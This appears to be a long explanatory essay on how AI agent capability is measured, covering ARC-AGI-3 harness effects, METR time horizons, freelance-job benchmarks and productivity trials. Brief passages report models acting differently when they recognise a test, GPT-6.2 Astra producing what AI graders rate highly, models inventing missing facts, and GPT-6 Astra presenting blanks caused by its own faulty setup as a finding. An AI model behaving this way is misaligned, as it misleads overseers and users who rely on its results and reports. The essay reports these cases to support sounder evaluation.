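If the human needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The "human" in this formula was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. By September, ARC Prize was describing the human baseline as the median player who finished the level. If the official scores use this easier baseline, it accounts for only a little of the rise since March, because the models could barely play then.

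In March 2026, the best of the four leading models that The Decoder lists scored 0.37%. In July, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol was still doing badly and found two causes in the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

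ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets them carry notes forward. The adapted setup uses the memory features each company designed for its own models.

| Model | Standard setup | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
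| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Better memory also made testing cheaper. According to the ARC Prize results that thezvi quotes, testing GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24,200 with the standard setup and $4,100 with the adapted one.

The setup also changed how much thinking time mattered. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none. In the standard setup, the model probably spent much of its extra thinking working out again what it had understood a move earlier.

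The standard and adapted setups also rank models differently. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72%, which must come from the adapted setup, where Astra leads.

### Whether the gain belongs to the model or the engineers

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score to the harness, the software around the model. The weights were the same in both setups, so they can't explain the 37-point difference.

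Other results show how much engineers can contribute. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-written scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with their scaffold, compared with 38.3% on the same public games with OpenAI's two settings. The scaffold had the model follow a strategy devised by people, which was to write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. The team also reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, so part of the gain came from repeated attempts.

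But the adapted setup contains no instructions on how to play. It preserves the model's own reasoning, and OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning available. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The settings also helped a weaker model far less. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The two models played different sets of games, but that is hardly enough to explain a gap of about 60 points.

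The case for crediting the model is stronger here, because memory software that contains no knowledge of the games cannot supply the ability to work out their rules. Firestone's advice about fair comparisons also supports crediting the model, since the human players kept their thoughts from one move to the next and the standard setup denied the models much of that. In contrast, engineers had supplied much of the solution in the hand-written scaffold that failed on an unfamiliar game. We can therefore usefully judge who deserves the credit by testing whether the help still works on tasks that its makers have never seen.

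The standard score instead measures how well a model copes when it has to choose for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future, fully general AI should manage that too. It declined to call GPT-6 Astra such a system, even though the model, with the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

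### What a failed test shows

The low scores from March were not enough to establish that the models of the time were unable to learn an unfamiliar game. Those models were probably much weaker than the ones from November, but the scores alone could not show how much of the failure was due to the models rather than to how they were tested.

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass the test only 30% of the time, because the setup gets in its way, and that a model without it would never pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is:

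(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

The failure lowered the tester's estimate only from 50% to 41%. If the setup let a capable model pass 95% of the time, the same failure would lower the estimate to about 5%. A failed test is strong evidence only if the tester has good reason to think a capable model would have passed.

Many failures have mundane causes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because of a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block software. They had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to step in once because the agent had lost track of where some login details were. A benchmark that allowed no human help might have recorded that run as a failure.

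A pass is usually better evidence about a model's ability than a failure, but it can also mislead. Kapoor and colleagues warn that test questions often leak into training data, and that developers can train for any task defined precisely enough to serve as a benchmark. Even a genuine success may be one lucky run among many, which proves that the task is possible but is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

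Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities before releasing a model. To rule out such an ability, a tester therefore has to try several ways of eliciting it, including fine-tuning, and put in at least as much effort as a determined user would.

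It is also unclear how long a negative result stays valid, because developers tend to build successful elicitation methods into their products. In July 2026, scoring above 95% on ARC-AGI-3's public games required a specialised scaffold. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not published, using memory settings that any customer could turn on.

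## Why long tasks fail: compounding errors and unreliable judgment

An agent that can do every step of a long job may still fail at it, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) states that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge each action requires.

### How small errors add up

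Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the task succeeds only if all n steps do. Then:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, a 50% chance of completing 69, and a 37% chance of completing 100. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it has a 50% chance of completing 693. To complete 69 steps 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 6,900 steps.

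Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.5% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

The formula holds only if steps fail independently and nobody repairs a mistake. An agent that catches and fixes 90% of its errors cuts its effective error rate from 1% to 0.1%. An error can also do more damage than the formula implies. If an agent misreads a column of dates at step 5, it may carry out the next 60 steps perfectly and still deliver a useless report.

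### How METR measures the length of a task

Steps are hard to count, since one person's single step is another's ten. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. In its current form it works as follows:

1. METR pays skilled people, mostly programmers, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates.
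2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

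The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

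In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January 2026 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among models released since 2023, it had doubled every 131 days, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days.

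### How much the horizons could be off

The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show where it would fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an early estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

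Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. But if METR had assigned its faster workers to the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and growth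 would seem slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

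### Whether agents have a half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Perhaps an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in human time, just as a radioactive atom runs the same risk of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life:

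success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

This model is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-day tasks would succeed at 64% of two-day tasks. The model also lets us calculate every other horizon from the 50% one. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), the 99% horizon about a 70th as long, and the 99.9% horizon about a 700th as long.

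For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the prediction was close. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its predicted 80% horizon is almost 4 hours, but METR estimated about 70 minutes.

Noise might account for much of this mismatch. If the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 were really 5 hours, at the bottom of METR's range, the predicted 80% horizon would fall to 97 minutes. But other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than predicted. tdo (2025), in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

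In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve has one more number, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t ÷ h)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton found values of k near 0.6 for most AI models. The table compares both predictions with METR's estimates.

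| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | Predicted by constant rate | Predicted with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |

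Assuming a constant rate gives estimates that are too optimistic for all five models, by more than a factor of three for the two versions of Opus. Assuming a falling rate gives estimates that are too optimistic for some models and too pessimistic for others, but always within a factor of 1.7. METR tested these models on largely the same tasks, so the five results are not independent.

A falling failure rate could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had already noted, rather than from agents becoming more careful as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on 30-minute tasks, 59% on one-hour tasks and 51% on 90-minute tasks. Success drops less with each added half hour because most failures on the hard tasks come early, even though the failure rate within each kind of task stays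 constant.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

An 80% horizon reflects missing skills as well as random errors. If an agent cannot do a third of the two-hour tasks at all, its success rate on two-hour tasks cannot exceed 67%, even if it never fails at the rest. Compounding errors explain why an agent sometimes fails at a task it can do, but not why GPT-5 failed every time at a third of the tasks.

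People also do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and by a wider margin than AI agents do. METR's human workers succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Hamilton's curve fits the human results with a k of about 0.37, which gives 22% at 12 hours. This may be because people are better at recovering from mistakes. It may also be because the results average strong workers with weak ones.

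The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability that much paid work requires. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon (the length of task it can complete 99% of the time) of about 10 minutes, while k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. Ord adds that the curves from METR and Hamilton fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ twentyfold. The actual 99% horizon of these agents is therefore unknown.

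### Losing count with the answers supplied

METR's tasks test knowledge, planning and care together. In 2025 Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues devised a test of execution alone. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task is simple and requires no planning or outside knowledge.

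Most of the models made no mistakes on the first turn, but their accuracy then fell. Even the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this part of the study, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn, as expected from the pⁿ formula.

But accuracy per turn also declined, which the formula does not allow for. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns and found that models, including larger ones, made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. A language model learns to continue text the way it began, and the most plausible continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

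Models that reasoned before answering did not. Reasoning also let them complete far more steps in one turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These models are now old, and developers have since made reasoning routine. But the experiment is still good evidence that a model can have all the knowledge a task requires and fail only because the task is long.

### Working out the right choice and making another

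Thomas Schmied and colleagues found a different kind of failure in 2025, which they called the knowing-doing gap. They had Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, play a game with several slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player who always uses the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. A standard rule solves this by giving each machine a score:

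score = average payout so far + a bonus for machines the player has seldom tried

In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln N ÷ n), where N is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays on that machine. Suppose machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 8 plays and machine B has paid 0.5 over 2. Adding the bonus to each average gives A a score of 1.36 and B a score of 2.02, so the player should try B, although A has paid better.

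Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to calculate the scores and then choose. It reasoned correctly 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still chose the machine with the best payout so far 58% of the time and the machine the rule recommended only 21%.

A tester who only asked the model to explain the rule would have rated it highly. Learning to predict text teaches a model to write good explanations but doesn't ensure that it will act on them. Schmied and colleagues narrowed this gap between explaining and acting with reinforcement learning, which scored the model on its actions. Today's leading models have had far more training of this kind, so the Gemma 2 figures are a poor guide to the current gap. They still show why testers should observe what an agent does as well as what it writes.

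### Guessing when the answer is missing

Long tasks also contain gaps, such as a missing file or a fact the agent doesn't know. A careful worker stops and asks, but many models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models a large set of factual questions and measures how often they answer anyway when they can't answer correctly. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

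These differences compound over a long task. If a task involves five facts that the agent lacks, and each is an independent chance to invent something, an agent that invents missing facts 59% of the time has a 1% chance of finishing without inventing any, compared with 82% for an agent that does so 4% of the time.

However, a model that rarely guesses is not necessarily accurate. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gets about 6% of all questions wrong, as does a model that knows 45% and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The second model leaves about half the questions unanswered, but its user knows which ones. That can make it more useful in a long task, because supplying a missing fact at step 20 is much easier than tracing an invented one at step 200.

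### What half the time is worth

The claim that AI can do 16-hour tasks caused some alarm in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the claim requires AI to succeed only half the time, which he considers a low bar. He also argued that the tasks are limited to software jobs that take a day or two, whereas an engineer may oversee a project for months. He added that METR has no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, and that there is no guarantee task lengths will keep doubling.

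METR accepts most of this. It chose a 50% success rate because that is the easiest to measure. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would distort it badly. If one task in 50 is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent scores 98%.

Marcus's point about reliability is stronger as a description of current agents than as an argument about progress. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, so agents' reliability was improving about as fast as their capability. METR expects the same trend at higher success rates but has not measured it.

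METR goes further than Marcus in acknowledging how clean its tasks are. They come with full instructions, and software can score the results. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and they also did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might do the same work much faster.

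### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Data from real work became available in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the success rate at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

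These figures test the two curves on tasks that METR did not choose. The longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, so a constant failure rate predicts 0.46², or 21%, success on them in October. A k of 0.6 predicts 31%, much closer to OpenAI's estimate of 35%. For March, the constant rate predicts 5% and a k of 0.6 predicts 11%, while OpenAI's estimate was 13%. In these estimates too, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

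The writer Ramez Naam used the same report in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. METR had expected a smaller gap, because an expert may be up to ten times faster than its newcomers.

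Part of the gap comes from how it is measured. The factors of 33 and 41 come from comparing data from real work with an extrapolation from general benchmark scores. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, about 4 hours, is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The 80% level also magnifies the difference, because success rates fall so gradually as tasks get longer that a slightly lower rate means a much shorter horizon. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a sixth of the 16 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview. Agents in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview, so the true gap is larger than sixfold, but it may not be much larger than the difference that timing people in different ways would produce.

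Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. But the 50% horizon grew at close to METR's rate for models since 2023. With k at 0.6, the rise from 23% to 46% means that this horizon grew from about 50 minutes to two and a half hours in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. OpenAI's agents seem to be taking on longer work about as fast as the benchmark suggests, but they started from a much lower point and their reliability has improved less.

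The same data qualify one of OpenAI's earlier claims. In September, an OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company put success at about one in three on tasks of less than a day. Both can be true, because the first describes capability and the second is closer to effective capability, but a manager who relied on the first to assign several days of work would usually be disappointed.

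### Work that calls for judgment

Agents can fail at a task because it requires judgment, not only because it is long. METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training models for such work is hard because it can't be graded automatically.

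Agents sometimes do better at other work than at writing code. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more success rates from the same report: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of the difference, if monitoring tasks tend to be short. But code for a company's own systems also has to fit with a great deal of existing software and with decisions that its engineers may never have written down. METR's programming tasks are self-contained, so they don't test this.

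Errors of judgment are also harder to catch than a crash or a failed test. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI still struggle to plan experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

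## How AI performs on real jobs, alone and with people

To find out how often AI delivers work that a client could use, researchers have given agents jobs that people had already done for pay. Agents working alone still fail most of these jobs. Other researchers have timed people doing their own work with different amounts of help from AI, but the effect of that help has proved hard to measure.

### Freelance projects

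The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers and kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality. They span 23 lines of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

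The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best agent successfully completed six projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators found 45.6% of the failed projects amateurish and 35.7% incomplete, with missing files or videos that broke off early. Technical faults, such as empty or corrupt files, affected 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

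Many of these faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the file. The Center for AI Safety therefore added a second agent to act as a demanding client when it tested newer models in July 2026. This agent inspects the work and sends it back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results.

| Agent | Maximum budget per project | Automation rate |
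|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | $30 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | $50 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | $150 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety first published a completion rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. With so few projects, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 21%, a range still far above the October 2025 result.

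Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise. Besides the critic, the 2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics processor when they needed one. Nobody has run the 2025 models in the new setup, so the contribution of each change is unknown. The new setup is closer to how a company would deploy an agent, so 15.8% is the better guide to what a customer could have got in July. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher.

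Failed attempts also raise the cost of each project an agent completes acceptably. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. On the same assumption, the 2025 leader cost $1,200 per accepted project. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust. But a customer would also have to pay someone to check which work was acceptable.

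AI cannot yet take over that inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed four older agents' projects at the same rate as people did, 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. For one job, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in design software and inspect it, and agents are still poor at using such software. thezvi observes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would make the problem worse.

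The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare two versions of an agent. But a company that relied on it to decide which jobs to hand over to AI would be badly misled.

On these jobs, agents were no less likely to succeed when the work would take a person longer, so the time horizons used to describe software tasks fit poorly here. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

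The index can show whether an agent working alone produces something a client would accept, which few other tests attempt. It excludes jobs that involve physical work, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to appear, so it provides little evidence about teaching or sales management. People score 100% by construction because each project comes with a successful human version. A second professional given the same brief would presumably disappoint some clients too.

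### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

An employer can judge AI's work by its own standards, while outside evaluators have to guess what a client would accept. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, which failed every task. Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks from work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported the results that October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

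Each task has a list of criteria that the organisation would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, because a model must meet every criterion before it can take over a task.

One pilot experiment shows how work can satisfy many criteria and still be unusable. GPT-6 Astra had to test how well several language models performed a task. It set the token budget, the maximum length a model may write before the software cuts it off, too low. In 22% of the runs, the model under test reached the limit before giving any answer.

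A careful researcher who saw that many blanks would suspect the setup, raise the limit and run the experiment again. Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when it has room to finish. If the blanks occur at random and count as wrong, it will score only 70%. In practice, the models that reason longest are likely to leave the most blanks, so the error could also reverse a ranking. The report on such an experiment might have sound code, clear charts and a well-written summary, but a mistake in the settings would still mislead anyone who acted on its main conclusion.

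Astra could operate the equipment but did not question its own result. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that agents proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. The agents did better at programming and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style, while a staff designer drew a simple one.

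An agent that scores 65% may have done less than two thirds of the work, because the criteria it meets may be the easier ones. Even a much higher score could leave most tasks unfinished, because misses add up across criteria, as errors do across the steps of a long task. An agent that independently meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time will meet all of them only 36% of the time.

The average also excludes making basic charts, a task Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, its average could stay at 65% while agents take over more of the work.

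Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models in November. None met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of general capability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours before their release. That is an extraordinary amount of exact work, but a computer can check every line of it, while no program can check whether a model's graphic is too crowded for Epoch AI's readers.

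These reports are unusually direct evidence because the organisation that would use the work judged it. But they cover only one small research group, whose standards may be stricter than most employers'.

### What an agent's improvement costs

When a job has no natural end point, researchers can measure how much improvement a given amount of money buys. METR, which measures time horizons, did this using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for a 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

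METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would have cost some $3,750 in human labour. METR calls the budget at which people and an agent achieve equal improvement the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

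The comparison includes the cost of success, which a pass rate does not measure. But the human figure is very uncertain. The agents also started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. An agent might compare much better with people on a program nobody had tried to speed up.

### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

Most people use AI as an assistant, so an agent's failures when working alone do not determine how useful AI is. A person can give it only the parts it does well and correct its mistakes. In early 2025, METR tested the effect of AI assistance in a randomised trial with sixteen experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

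The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers would think it had taken 48.

A simple calculation shows how a capable assistant can slow a person down. Suppose the AI's attempt is either usable or worthless, and the person does the task by hand if it is worthless:

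time with AI = time to instruct and check + (1 − p) × time by hand

AI saves time only if p, the chance that its attempt is usable, is greater than the time to instruct and check it divided by the time to do the task by hand. Suppose p is 50% and instructing and checking take 20 minutes. A newcomer who would need an hour by hand finishes in 50 minutes on average. An expert who would need half an hour by hand takes 35 minutes on average, which is 17% longer than by hand. The AI is equally good in both cases, but the expert has less time to save.

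This fits the trial, because its programmers knew their projects and had high standards for what went into them, but it does not explain why they misjudged the effect. Perhaps reading and correcting code feels like less work than writing it, even when it takes more time.

The random assignment makes the slowdown good evidence about those people, projects and tools, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, similar trials could find that work takes anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even without further progress in AI. The reanalysis put the chance that the average effect was a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. Its assumption about variation comes from other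 fields, but it is still fair to warn against generalising from sixteen programmers to the whole profession.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but had trouble recruiting programmers. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR as saying it dropped the old method mainly because many more programmers were declining to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Programmers who expect to gain the most from AI have the strongest reason to decline.

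The bias can be large. Suppose AI halves the working time of five programmers and makes no difference to another five. The average saving is 25%, but if the five who benefit refuse to join the trial, it will find no saving.

METR (2026) blamed this selection mainly on rising expectations of AI, but it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers had started choosing tasks that suited their agents. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time each task took.

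METR concluded in February 2026 that AI probably helped programmers more than it had a year earlier, but it called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The 2025 experiment that found a slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of current tools, although no equally good experiment has replaced it.

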